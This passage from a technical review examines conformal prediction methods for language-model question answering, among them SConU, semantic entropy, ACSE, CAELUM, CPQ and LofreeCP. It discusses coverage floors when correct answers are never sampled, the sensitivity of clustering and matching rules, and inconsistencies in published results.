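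SConU leaves the choice of nonconformity score open. On multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues use one minus a weighted average of the option's probability and its sample frequency, and give frequency all the weight when logits are unavailable. Unlike ConU, SConU keeps calibration questions for which no sampled response is correct. This limits how low the error rate can go, since no threshold can recover a correct answer that was never sampled. If m of the n calibration questions have no correct response, Wang and colleagues give the lowest manageable error rate as m/(n + 1). The usual threshold requires a slightly higher rate, (m + 1)/(n + 1). For example, with 99 calibration questions, 20 of them without a correct response, a permitted error rate of 20% would set the threshold at the 80th smallest score, but only 79 questions have a correct response to score.

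The screening had its largest effect when calibration and test subjects differed. With LLaMA-3.1-8B calibrated on psychology questions from MMLU-Pro and a permitted error rate of 28%, the error rate on mathematics questions was 83% before screening and 15% after. The 15% covers only the questions that passed the screen, so its practical value depends on how many mathematics questions the method declined.

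The evidence is weaker within a single subject. On health questions with Qwen-2-7B, screening reduced the average error rate from 10.19% to 9.38% at a permitted rate of 10%. The initial excess of 0.19 points over the permitted rate is well within chance, because the error rate had a standard deviation of 2.85 points over 100 splits, which gives the average a standard error of about 0.3 points. Random splits of one question set are also exchangeable by design, although Wang and colleagues treat averages above the permitted rate as a sign that exchangeability has failed.

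The table gives SConU's most useful result for free text, the average set sizes before and after Wang and colleagues merged responses with the same meaning.

| Model | TriviaQA: before | TriviaQA: after | CoQA: before | CoQA: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.07 | 1.08 | 8.65 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.77 | 1.05 | 8.80 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.18 | 1.03 | 8.84 | 1.03 |

A set of eight or nine responses usually contained only one answer. Larger models had larger sets before responses with the same meaning were merged and smaller sets afterward, so raw counts rank the models in the wrong order. When a model repeats an answer, the repeated responses get the same low score and all enter the set together. For the same reason, the average of 1.03 for LLaMA-3-70B in the ConU results cannot be a count of raw responses. Set sizes from different papers are comparable only if each paper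 counts meanings.

### Semantic entropy describes the question

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. It measures how widely the responses spread over meanings:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

Semantic entropy for the planet question, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is 0.90. Counting every distinct string as its own answer would raise the entropy to 1.70 and make the model seem far less certain than it is.

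Semantic entropy has one value per question, so it cannot rank Jupiter, Saturn and Mercury. Cluster share can rank them, but it does not reflect how the remaining responses are distributed. If the four responses that disagree with Jupiter each named a different planet, Jupiter's cluster score would still be 0.4, while the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.23. Neither measure detects a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, because all its responses fall into one cluster, with an entropy of 0 and a cluster score of 0.

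Semantic entropy is also not clearly the best measure of a question's uncertainty. The ConU paper compares such measures by AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets wrong receives a higher uncertainty than one it gets right. The ConU score of a response from the largest cluster had an average AUROC of 0.822 on TriviaQA and 0.652 on MedQA. A version of semantic entropy that used token probabilities averaged 0.769 and 0.555.

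### Adaptive conformal semantic entropy

Karimi and colleagues' method, ACSE, combines both kinds of measure. It samples ten responses, clusters them and gives each response a partial membership in every cluster. The average memberships are the cluster weights, and the entropy of these weights, divided by log K, gives an uncertainty u between 0 and 1. If there is only one cluster, u = 0.

ACSE then raises u when the clusters look unreliable, for example when the largest one is small or loosely packed. With an inflation factor λ between 1 and 2, the adjusted uncertainty is

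û = λu / (1 + (λ − 1)u).

The nonconformity score of a response is

S = ½ × (û + 1 − φ),

where φ is the response's membership in its best-matching cluster multiplied by that cluster's weight. The φ term ranks the answers to one question, and û, like the entropy term in LofreeCP, makes the cut-off stricter on questions where the samples disagree.

The partial memberships are much more even than they should be. Before normalisation, a response's membership in a cluster is ½ × (1 + cosine similarity), so its membership in an unrelated cluster is still half that of a perfect match. Suppose the answer is Sydney in nine responses and Canberra in one, and the two answers have a cosine similarity of 0. The cluster weights are then 0.63 and 0.37, and u is 0.95, whereas the plain shares of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.47. Karimi and colleagues illustrate the same nine-to-one split with weights of 0.87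 and 0.13, but their formula would produce those weights only if the two answers' vectors pointed in almost opposite directions. With the published formula, u is 0 when the software finds one cluster and usually close to 1 when it finds more, so the score depends heavily on the clustering cut-off.

The table gives their results for ACSE and two earlier conformal methods, DDCRP-CP and the Conformal Abstention Policy (CAP).

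| Target | ACSE: coverage | ACSE: set size | CAP: coverage | CAP: set size | DDCRP-CP: coverage | DDCRP-CP: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.5% | 1.32 | 95.3% | 1.72 | 94.1% | 1.95 |
| 90% | 93.9% | 1.07 | 90.2% | 1.32 | 92.3% | 1.45 |
| 80% | 84.2% | 1.08 | 82.7% | 1.15 | 81.0% | 1.22 |

ACSE has the smallest sets and the highest coverage at every target, but "coverage" here means the share of correct sampled responses included in the sets, not the usual share of questions whose set contains a correct answer. If one question has ten correct responses and another has one, keeping the ten and dropping the one gives 91% coverage by this definition and 50% by the usual one.

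The set sizes are also hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, a set contains individual responses. Sets averaging 1.07 responses could then include 93.9% of the correct ones only if, on average, at most 1.14 of the ten responses to each question were correct. The models were far more accurate than that, so the sizes are presumably counts of meanings. Even so, the average should not rise from 1.07 to 1.08 when the target falls from 90% to 80%, because a lower threshold cannot add anything to a set.

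Other figures in the same comparison are inconsistent. ACSE can also decline to answer a question, and Karimi and colleagues report how many questions it accepts, how many of those it gets wrong, and what share of the correctly answered questions it accepts. Together, these figures imply that the model answered about 55% of questions correctly at the 95% target, 75% at 90% and 88% at 80%. The model's accuracy cannot depend on the target, so ACSE's advantage over the other methods needs confirmation.

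### Several versions of each question in CAELUM

CAELUM, which Azizi published in November 2026, changes how the responses are sampled. The model writes five clarifications of the question and then gives ten answers to each, for 50 responses. The clarifications are rewordings if the question is factual, but are meant to spell out different interpretations if it is ambiguous. Azizi's example of an ambiguous question is the capital of South Africa, which depends on the branch of government.

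The software pools the 50 responses and applies the greedy clustering described above. Suppose 30 are Pretoria, 15 are Cape Town and 5 are Bloemfontein. With u = 0, the cumulative scores are 0, 0.6 and 0.9, so a threshold of 0.7 keeps Pretoria and Cape Town. A calibration question gets the maximum score of 1 if no cluster matches its reference answer. The full method also divides each score by a question-level weight that reflects how much the responses vary.

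The largest cluster always scores 0, so no set is empty, but the ties at 0 have the same effect as in APS with u = 0. With Qwen3-8B on AmbigInst, a set of short tasks that are often ambiguous, the largest cluster matched the reference on 94% of questions. So at a 90% target, every set contained exactly one cluster, and coverage was 93.5%.

### Splitting and merging

If the software splits one meaning into several clusters, the sets become longer. For example, if it separates Jupiter's six responses into groups of four and two, the best cluster score for the right answer rises from 0.4 to 0.6. When this happens on many calibration questions, the threshold rises and admits more wrong answers. Some sets also list the same answer twice, but the coverage is still valid.

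Merging different meanings is more dangerous because it makes the results look better. If Jupiter and Saturn fall into one cluster, its share is 0.9 and its score is 0.1. CAELUM represents each cluster by its most frequent string, which here would be "Saturn". But its matching rule can also use the other members, so a set that shows the user only "Saturn" could count as containing Jupiter.

Azizi measured the combined effect by reanalyzing the same Qwen3-8B responses with each of four sentence encoders, using the same cut-offs. "Matched" is the share of all questions for which at least one cluster matches the reference answer.

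| Encoder | TriviaQA: matched | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: set size | PopQA: matched | PopQA: coverage | PopQA: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 75.3% | 76.7% | 2.02 | 52.2% | 52.7% | 2.13 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 78.0% | 81.1% | 1.82 | 53.6% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 1.28 | 76.2% | 72.7% | 1.65 |
| e5-large-v2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.00 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.00 |

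Azizi reports that the clustering broke down in the last row, where e5-large-v2 merged far too many answers at a cut-off of 0.7. The row's apparently perfect result, with one answer per set and every question covered, is therefore misleading. Each encoder has its own typical range of similarities, so a cut-off that suits one can be useless for another. The experiment changed the encoder for both clustering and matching at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

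Karimi and colleagues also compared four encoders, including a BGE and an E5 model, and found almost no difference, with average set sizes between 1.09 and 1.11. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless Karimi and colleagues used a different E5 model or adjusted the cut-off for each encoder. When they varied the cut-off itself, it mattered a great deal. They measured how well the resulting uncertainty separated right from wrong answers:

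| Minimum similarity for merging | AUROC | Effect on clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | Splits paraphrases |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | Splits minor variations in wording |
| 0.65 | 0.83 | Groups equivalent answers |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | Merges similar but distinct answers |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | Merges contradictory answers |

### The matching rule defines coverage

A prediction set for a multiple-choice question either contains the correct option or doesn't. For free-text answers, researchers need a rule for deciding whether a response means the same as the reference answer, and coverage is the share of sets that contain a response meeting that rule. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) uses exact match for multiple choice and "semantic admissibility" for open questions. Conformal calibration achieves the target coverage under whichever rule the researchers choose, even if that rule is a poor test of correctness.

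ConU counts a response as correct if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.7, as scored by a model that reads both texts together. CAELUM applies seven tests in turn and accepts a response if it passes any of them. The tests include one text containing the other, a word overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words) above 0.25, and an embedding similarity above 0.4. These tests are lenient enough to match "Battle of Waterloo" with "Battle of Hastings", which share two of four distinct words, an overlap of 0.5. In one case, a PopQA reference answer consisted only of a flag emoji, which the software reduced to an empty string that matched every response. This affected only six of 10,520 labels.

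Azizi checked for matches that the rule had missed by giving the 4,118 unmatched cases to two language-model judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged 168 of them to be matches, which raised the match rate by at most five percentage points for any combination of model and dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash confirmed only 73 of the 168. The two judges agreed on 97.4% of the cases, but mostly because the great majority were clear non-matches. Nobody audited the roughly 6,400 cases that the rule had accepted, where a lenient rule is most likely to be wrong.

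False matches both lower the true coverage and shrink the sets. Suppose a rule wrongly accepts the largest cluster on 50 of 1,000 calibration questions. Those questions get low scores, although their correct answers would have scored higher, so the threshold falls. Measured coverage on new questions is still about 90%, but around five points of it come from sets where the answer marked correct is wrong.

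Researchers can tune the encoder, the cut-off and the matching rule without losing the guarantee if they tune on separate questions and fix all three before calibrating. Azizi points out that the match rate is a poor target for this tuning. Tuning for it would have led to choosing e5-large-v2 in the comparison of encoders above.

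## When the correct answer is never sampled

One of the trivia questions in Azizi's experiments asks which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses. Of Qwen3-8B's 50 responses, 36 named Antwerp and 14 named Madrid. The reference answer is Amsterdam. Nonconformity scores are only used to choose which sampled answers to keep, so no score or threshold could have put Amsterdam in the answer set.

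Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the options are given in advance, so the prediction set can include one that the model never gave. In free text, the samples are the only candidates. An answer with probability p is missing from N independent samples with probability (1 − p)^N. For an answer with a probability of 0.05, this probability is about 60% with 10 samples and 36% with 20.

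Access to logits does not remove the limit. *Beyond Surface Statistics* computes its score from the model's hidden states, and *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities, but both methods draw their candidates by sampling. With logits, a user could compute the probability of "Amsterdam", but only if it was already a candidate.

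### The lowest attainable error rate

Suppose that m of the n calibration questions have no correct answer among their samples. If the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, the new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the probability that it has no correct sample is the average share of such questions among all n + 1. This share is m/(n + 1), or (m + 1)/(n + 1) if the new question is one of them. Any method that returns only sampled answers therefore has an error rate of at least m/(n + 1), on average over calibration sets.

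Split conformal prediction needs an error rate α of at least (m + 1)/(n + 1), the slightly higher minimum already given for SConU. *Beyond Surface Statistics* gives an infinite score to each calibration question without a correct sample, because it has no correct answer to score. These m infinite scores rank last, so the threshold is finite only if its rank, ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, is at most n − m.

Infinite scores enlarge the sets even when the threshold is finite, because they use up part of the permitted error. With 999 calibration questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. The table shows how lenient this threshold must be on the questions that have a correct sample.

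| Questions without a correct sample | Share of the other questions that the threshold must cover |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% |
| 50 | 94.8% |
| 80 | 97.9% |
| 95 | 99.6% |
| 99 | 100% |
| 100 or more | Threshold is infinite |

If the correct answer is never sampled for 95 questions, a few badly ranked correct answers determine the threshold for every prediction set. At 100 such questions, every set contains all the sampled answers, and coverage equals the share of questions with a correct sample.

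This is common in Azizi's main results. The tests used a 90% target, three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and six datasets. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, coverage equaled the share of test questions with a matching response. The lowest coverage was 20.7%, for Gemma-4-E4B on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. The choice of score hardly matters in this situation. In a wider test with 30 combinations, 97.7% of the prediction sets contained every sampled answer when CAELUM gave no weight to variation within clarifications. Varying that weight changed the size of only 3.7% of the sets.

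The coverage proof in *Beyond Surface Statistics* fails when the threshold is infinite. It assumes that the new question's score is at or below the threshold exactly when the prediction set contains a correct answer. If the score and the threshold are both infinite, the score meets this condition, but the set contains no correct answer. The paper's main text avoids the error by restricting the guarantee to error rates above the floor.

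Li and colleagues tested the floor with five open models on six datasets, using 20 samples per question. Coverage typically missed the target when the permitted error rate was below m/(n + 1), and met it or stayed close to it above that rate. The 20 samples often contained a correct answer when the model's most likely answer was wrong, so a prediction set can be useful even when 90% coverage can't be achieved.

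### Leaving out questions without a correct sample

Some methods avoid infinite scores by calibrating only on questions that have a correct sample. The guarantee then becomes

P(the set contains a correct answer | the samples contain one) ≥ 1 − α.

If α = 0.1 and 80% of questions have a correct sample, the 90% guarantee on those questions ensures only 72% coverage over all questions, and overall coverage cannot exceed 80%. Users also can't tell whether the guarantee applies to a new question unless they already know its correct answer.

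Leaving out questions with no correct sample makes the prediction sets smaller. If 80 of the 999 calibration questions have no correct sample, removing them moves the threshold from the 900th smallest score to the 828th. The sets then cover about 90% of the remaining questions instead of 98%. A method that drops these questions can look more precise than one that keeps them, even if both use the same nonconformity score.

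ConU's guarantee depends on this restriction, so its reported coverage of more than 90% is best read as coverage of questions for which at least one sampled answer is correct. According to Li and colleagues, several other methods implicitly make the same assumption, including the one in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* by Kaur and colleagues (2024).

SConU and *Beyond Surface Statistics* keep calibration questions whose correct answer was never sampled, and accept that this limits how low an error rate they can guarantee. *Beyond Surface Statistics* argues that filtering these questions out changes the mix of calibration questions, which can be especially harmful when the test questions come from another subject. Its free-text results use a permitted error rate of 30%, a much easier target than the usual 10%.

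Quach and colleagues' conformal language modeling (CLM) calibrates rules for when to stop sampling and which responses to reject. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* argues that CLM and related methods such as LofreeCP give valid sets only up to the coverage the model can reach with a few samples.

### More samples and larger models

Drawing more samples lowers the floor, but with diminishing returns, because the failures that remain are mostly answers that the model almost never gives.

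Azizi measured how often the saved responses to a question included one that matched the reference answer, using subsets of 5 to 50 responses. In the 26 combinations of model and dataset where five responses included a match for fewer than 90% of questions, using all 50 raised the match rate by 3.0 to 13.8 percentage points. Adding five responses raised the rate by an average of 2.2 points at the start and 0.3 points near the end. On PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity, the highest match rate with 50 responses was 57.2%.

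A larger model helped on most datasets, but some questions still had no matching response. The table gives the share of questions with a matching response when Azizi drew 50 responses per question from each of two Qwen models.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 84.3% |
| AmbigQA | 64.0% | 77.5% |
| OpenNQ | 61.3% | 72.0% |
| AmbigInst | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| SimpleQA | 35.0% | 36.6% |
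| PopQA | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| All questions | 61.1% | 66.0% |

In a separate run with a 90% target, Qwen3-32B's coverage ranged from 39.0% on SimpleQA to 96.2% on AmbigInst, the only dataset where it reached the target. Both models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and they ran with thinking switched off. A stronger model should have a lower floor, but these results do not show how much lower.

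Combining models can also help, since they do not all fail on the same questions. In a pilot, Azizi paired each of four models with Phi-4. The first model's responses contained a match on 62.9% of questions on average, Phi-4's on 71.3%, and the two together on 76.6%. But when a policy sent Qwen3-32B only the questions most likely to fail, almost none of the PopQA questions that the method would otherwise have declined were answered correctly.

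### Allowing the set to include "something else"

CPQ, the method in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, adds an "everything else" label that stands for every answer the model has not produced. A set with this label always covers the correct answer, so any coverage target becomes attainable. The label gives the user little information, so the aim is to use it as rarely as possible. If 80% of questions have a correct sample, at least 10% of the sets need the label to reach 90% coverage, and more do if the label often appears on questions that already have a correct sample.

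CPQ decides where to put the label by estimating the missing mass, which is the probability that the correct answer is not among the samples. It uses the Good–Turing estimator, published by I. J. Good in 1953:

estimated missing mass = N₁/t,

where t is the number of samples and N₁ is the number of answers that appear exactly once. Many one-off answers suggest that further samples would keep producing new ones. For the earlier planet question, with six responses for Jupiter, three for Saturn and one for Mercury, N₁ is 1 and the estimate is 0.10.

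In the experiments, CPQ scales down the cluster shares to make room for the missing mass. Jupiter's estimated probability becomes 0.54, Saturn's 0.27 and Mercury's 0.09. The scores are

sampled answer: 1 − its estimated probability

"everything else": 2 − the estimated missing mass.

Jupiter scores 0.46, Saturn 0.73, Mercury 0.91 and the label 1.90. The label's score is never below 1, so a prediction set includes the label only if it also includes all the sampled answers.

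A calibration question without a correct sample now gets the label's score instead of an infinite one. If such questions are rarer than the permitted error rate, the threshold normally stays below 1 and no set contains the label. If they are more common, the threshold rises above 1 and every set contains all the sampled answers. The sets for questions with the highest estimated missing mass also contain the label. At a threshold of 1.7, for example, a set includes the label when answers sampled only once make up at least 30% of the responses.

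The paper proves that this ordering is optimal if the model's sampling probabilities are the true ones. The proof extends the argument for the softmax score. Including a candidate adds its probability to coverage but carries a penalty, which is 1 for a sampled answer and much larger for the label. The optimal sets contain the candidates with the highest ratio of probability to penalty.

#### When to stop sampling

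CPQ also varies the number of samples between questions. For a fixed total number of samples, the average missing mass is lowest when sampling for each question stops once one more sample would reduce that question's missing mass by less than a cut-off shared by all questions.

One more sample helps only if it produces the correct answer and the first t samples all missed it. The expected reduction is therefore Σ p²(1 − p)^t, summed over the possible answers. The expected number of answers that appear exactly twice in t + 2 samples is (t + 2)(t + 1)/2 times the same sum. This leads to the estimate

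reduction from one more sample ≈ 2N₂/t²,

where N₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice. If two answers have each appeared twice in ten responses, the estimated reduction is 0.04.

The estimate is 0 when all the responses agree, because there seems to be nothing left to find. It is also 0 when they all differ, because a single extra sample is unlikely to find the correct answer. After one response the estimate is always 0, so the software has to draw a few responses before applying the rule. CPQ chooses the cut-off on a separate part of the calibration data to keep the average number of samples within a set limit.

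#### Results for CPQ

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B on two reasoning tasks, about geometric shapes and dates, and Mixtral-8x7B on GSM8K. Each task had 250 or 300 questions, half of them for calibration. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* compares CPQ with CLM and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, after adding the "everything else" label to both. CPQ's sampling budget either matched theirs or equaled the smaller of their two budgets. "Label" in the table is the share of sets that contain "everything else".

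| Task and target | CLM: coverage | CLM: label | SCOPE-Gen: coverage | SCOPE-Gen: label | CPQ: coverage | CPQ: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 60% | 58% | 40% | 68% | 38% | 61% | 7% |
| Shapes, 90% | 88% | 77% | 95% | 93% | 90% | 76% |
| Dates, 70% | 68% | 32% | 78% | 51% | 71% | 25% |
| Dates, 90% | 84% | 63% | 96% | 92% | 90% | 72% |
| GSM8K, 90% | 89% | 54% | 86% | 10% | 89% | 0% |
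| GSM8K, 95% | 93% | 70% | 93% | 61% | 95% | 16% |

CPQ's advantage is clearest on GSM8K, where it needed no labels to match CLM's 89% coverage. On the shapes task with a 90% target, CPQ and CLM both used the label on about three sets in four. SCOPE-Gen used the label heavily, partly because it exceeded the target. The comparison also favours CPQ because CLM and SCOPE-Gen were not designed to use the label sparingly.

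Putting the label on fewer sets can mean listing more answers. With GPT-4o on SimpleQA and a 60% target, CPQ put the label on 4% of sets and listed 3.47 answers on average, while a simpler method with a fixed number of samples put it on 16% and listed 0.85. At an 80% target, the label appeared on 40% of CPQ's sets and 48% of the simpler method's.

Azizi's test of CPQ's scores gave much less favourable results. It used 29 combinations of model and dataset, with 50 responses per question and no adaptive stopping. The label appeared on 84.8% of sets on average, and on every set in 24 of the 29 combinations. Counting the label, coverage was 98.7% against a target of 90%.

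The museum question illustrates a likely reason. Neither Antwerp nor Madrid appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is 0 and the label gets the maximum score of 2. If more than a tenth of the calibration questions fail in this way, the threshold is 2 and every set gets the label. Azizi's other figures support this explanation, because the Good–Turing estimate caught 90% of the questions without a correct sample only when it flagged every question. The estimator measures how much of the model's own distribution remains unsampled, which can be close to zero when the model is confidently wrong.

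Azizi also trained a detector on features of the question and its responses, including several measures of disagreement. It put the label on 45.9% of sets, with coverage of 92.4%. The correct answer was missing in 56.9% of the labeled cases. But the detector's training data included the same questions answered by other models, so it might do worse on new questions.

### Predicting which questions have a correct sample

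Another option, from CAELUM, is to predict before sampling whether the responses will contain a match. A classifier makes this prediction from the question alone, using its embedding and simple features such as length and first word. The user then calibrates and tests only on the questions the classifier selects.

Let ρ be the share of selected questions that turn out to have no matching response. Azizi's theorem states that

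1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage on selected questions ≤ 1 − ρ.

The upper bound holds because a set cannot cover an answer that the model did not produce. For the lower bound, ordinary calibration ensures that the new question's score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the set can lack a correct answer only if no response matches, and the probability of no match is at most ρ.

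The lower bound is pessimistic when the score is unweighted and the calibration set is large. If ρ is greater than α, the threshold admits every sampled answer and coverage is close to 1 − ρ. If ρ is smaller than α, the threshold stays below the score assigned to unmatched questions, and coverage is about 1 − α or higher.

With a 90% target, mean coverage was 74% on the selected questions and 65% on all questions. These averages come from 78 of 120 evaluations, covering models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Azizi left out the rest because the classifier was close to chance on the calibration questions or its training data contained only one class. This filtering used the calibration answers, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the remaining evaluations. Coverage is nine points higher on the selected questions because the classifier picks questions that the model is more likely to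 answer correctly. It cannot add a missing answer to any prediction set.

A separate audit with no exclusions shows the downside of a more selective classifier. The table gives average results for three cut-offs on the predicted probability of a match, with the range the theorem implies for a 90% target.

| Cut-off | Questions selected | Selected questions without a match (ρ) | Range for coverage |
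|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 32.9% | 57.1–67.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.8% | 26.5% | 63.5–73.5% |
| 0.7 | 19.2% | 16.1% | 73.9–83.9% |

Better information about the question can help. On PopQA, adding the popularity of the question's subject to a simpler classifier lowered ρ from 29.0% to 24.3% and increased the share of questions selected from 39.7% to 45.8%. Coverage on the selected questions still cannot exceed about 76%.

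## Set sizes with and without logits on the same questions

A user who can read the logits can also draw samples, so they have at least as much information as a user who can only sample. How well samples can replace logits depends on whether the samples contain information that a single reading of the probabilities misses.

### What samples can add

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter at a temperature of 1, the software draws that letter from the softmax probabilities. The sampled frequencies are therefore noisy estimates of probabilities that can be computed exactly from the logits. An option with a probability of 0.30 makes up 30% of 20 samples on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Anyone with the logits could simulate such counts, so if a frequency-based score gives smaller sets than a logit-based one, the gain comes from how the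 score combines the counts, or from chance.

Truncated sampling makes sample frequencies a less accurate estimate of the model's probabilities. Many programs sample only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough to reach a total probability such as 0.9. If four options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three, and the fourth never appears however many samples the user draws.

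Samples carry more information when the model reasons before it answers, because a single run shows only one chain of reasoning. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) describes self-consistency as sampling a pool of complete reasoning chains and aggregating their answers. This estimates each answer's probability over all chains.

A user with log-probabilities can also sample several chains and average the letter's probability over them. This average is never noisier than a count, because it avoids the randomness of sampling a letter after each chain. In the earlier example, 70% of chains reach B, 30% reach D, and the model assigns 99% probability to whichever letter the chain reached. With 20 chains, the estimate for B has a standard deviation of 0.103 from counting letters and 0.100 from averaging probabilities. Logits therefore barely reduce the noise when each chain has already nearly determined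 the answer, though they remove it completely when there is no reasoning.

In free text, samples also show how the model spreads its probability over different wordings of the same answer, as with the four versions of "Jupiter". A user with logits can add up the likelihoods of these wordings, but has to sample to find the wordings first.

### LofreeCP against sequence likelihood

The most direct comparison is from 2024 and is now dated, because its main model, Llama-2-13B, is far weaker than current ones. Su and colleagues tested LofreeCP, which adds entropy and similarity terms to the frequency score, against three methods that use token probabilities: sequence likelihood with ordinary split conformal prediction, SAPS, and conformal language modeling (CLM). They used 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and 5,000 from WebQuestions, which collects questions people asked a search engine, and averaged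 the results over 50 trials.

The table gives average set sizes. The last two columns give size-stratified coverage, that of the worst group by set size.

| Questions and permitted error | LofreeCP | Likelihood | CLM | SAPS | Worst group: LofreeCP | Worst group: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 20% | 2.19 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 2.74 | 79.0% | 75.7% |
| TriviaQA, 25% | 1.43 | 1.59 | 1.55 | 1.80 | 74.5% | 70.0% |
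| TriviaQA, 30% | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.55 | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| WebQuestions, 35% | 5.33 | 4.61 | 4.54 | 5.19 | 61.1% | 46.7% |
| WebQuestions, 40% | 2.68 | 3.01 | 2.86 | 3.39 | 60.0% | 49.3% |
| WebQuestions, 45% | 1.60 | 2.02 | 1.81 | 2.40 | 60.1% | 55.8% |
| WebQuestions, 50% | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.86 | 59.9% | 57.8% |

Overall coverage was within a percentage point of the target, except that likelihood reached 61.6% on WebQuestions when the target was 60%. The set sizes are therefore comparable. LofreeCP had the smallest sets in six of the seven rows. In the other row, the strictest setting on WebQuestions, its sets were larger than those of all three logit-based methods.

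The worst group's coverage is harder to interpret because Su and colleagues left out empty sets, which never contain the correct answer, and groups with at most a tenth of the test questions. This is why the worst group on TriviaQA can have 76.7% coverage when overall coverage is only 70.3%. At a permitted error of 45% on TriviaQA, LofreeCP's worst group had 84.1% coverage, but the sets averaged 0.66 answers, so at least a third of them were empty.

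#### Short lists and long lists

Two simpler baselines in the same experiment isolate the ranking of answers within each question. One returns the K sampled answers with the highest likelihood, and the other returns the K most frequent. Neither has entropy or similarity terms. On WebQuestions with Llama-2-13B, the two produced lists of almost equal length:

| Average answers per list | Coverage, ranked by likelihood | Coverage, ranked by frequency |
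|---|---|---|
| 1.97 | 50.6% | 53.7% |
| 2.91 | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| 3.8 | 61.6% | 60.0% |
| 6.2 | 66.4% | 65.1% |

Frequency is better at picking the top one or two answers, and likelihood is slightly better for longer lists. On TriviaQA, the most frequent answer was right on 66.5% of questions and the most likely one on 62.4%. Likelihood probably does better on longer lists because it can rank answers that are tied on frequency. The leading answers appear many times, so their counts are fairly reliable, but most of the rest appear only once or twice, which leaves many of them tied.

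This also fits LofreeCP's worse result at the strictest setting on WebQuestions, where the sets had to include many rarely sampled answers. WizardLM, a 13-billion-parameter model, showed the same reversal on TriviaQA. At a permitted error of 25%, its LofreeCP sets averaged 4.07 answers, against 3.29 for likelihood and 3.01 for CLM. At 30%, LofreeCP had the smallest sets, averaging 1.92 answers, against 2.15 for likelihood and 2.20 for CLM. WizardLM did not show this reversal on WebQuestions, and Vicuna-7B did not show it on either dataset.

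Su and colleagues chose the permitted error rates separately for each model and dataset, based on what the model could reach. The strictest was 20%, or 80% coverage, so the results provide little evidence about the common 90% target, where rarely sampled answers matter more.

#### What the likelihood baseline lacked

Su and colleagues tuned the weights of LofreeCP's two extra terms on a quarter of the questions. The likelihood score had no such terms, although a user with logits could add them. In a separate test on TriviaQA, frequency alone gave sets about 50% larger than those from the full LofreeCP score, so it would probably have given larger sets than likelihood in the main experiment. The comparison shows that a tuned score without logits can match an untuned score with them, but not that the logits were useless.

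The baseline also depends on how it corrects for length. Su and colleagues divided the log-likelihood of an answer with L tokens by ((5 + L)/6)^0.6. The divisor is only 1.28 for four tokens, compared with 4 for an ordinary average over tokens. In the earlier example, "Paris" had a probability of 0.50 and a four-token answer with the same meaning had 0.23. Their correction raises the longer answer to 0.32, still well below "Paris", while averaging over tokens raises it to 0.69. They did not report how other corrections would have changed the set sizes.

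The appendix results contain an error. For Vicuna-7B on WebQuestions, CLM and SAPS have identical coverage, worst-group coverage and set size at all four error rates. Two such different methods would not produce twelve identical figures, so at least one row must be a copy.

#### Sixteen MMLU subjects

Su and colleagues also compared LofreeCP with the softmax score and SAPS on multiple-choice questions from 16 MMLU subjects, at a permitted error rate of 20%. With 20 samples per question, LofreeCP had the smallest sets in nine subjects and tied for the smallest in three. SAPS alone had the smallest sets in three subjects, and softmax had the smallest only in ties. Su and colleagues list marketing among LofreeCP's ties, but also say its sets there were slightly larger than those of both logit-based methods.

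These samples contained no information that was missing from the logits. The prompt told the model to reason step by step but ended with the words that introduce the option letter, so the model had no room to reason, and it sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. LofreeCP's advantage must therefore come from its extra terms, their tuning or chance. An entropy term can help when the errors in a model's probabilities vary between questions, but the softmax score could have used the same correction.

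The tuning is also less reliable here than on TriviaQA. Several of the 16 subjects have only about 100 questions, which leaves about 25 for choosing the weights and 25 for testing.

### Conformal language modeling

CLM differs from the other baselines because it calibrates the sampling itself. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build each answer set one response at a time, using three thresholds:

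1. Sample a response, and reject it if its length-normalised likelihood is below λ₂.
2. Reject it if its word overlap with a response already in the set is above λ₁. Otherwise add it to the set.
3. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set has reached λ₃, or if the budget of 20 samples has run out. Otherwise sample again.

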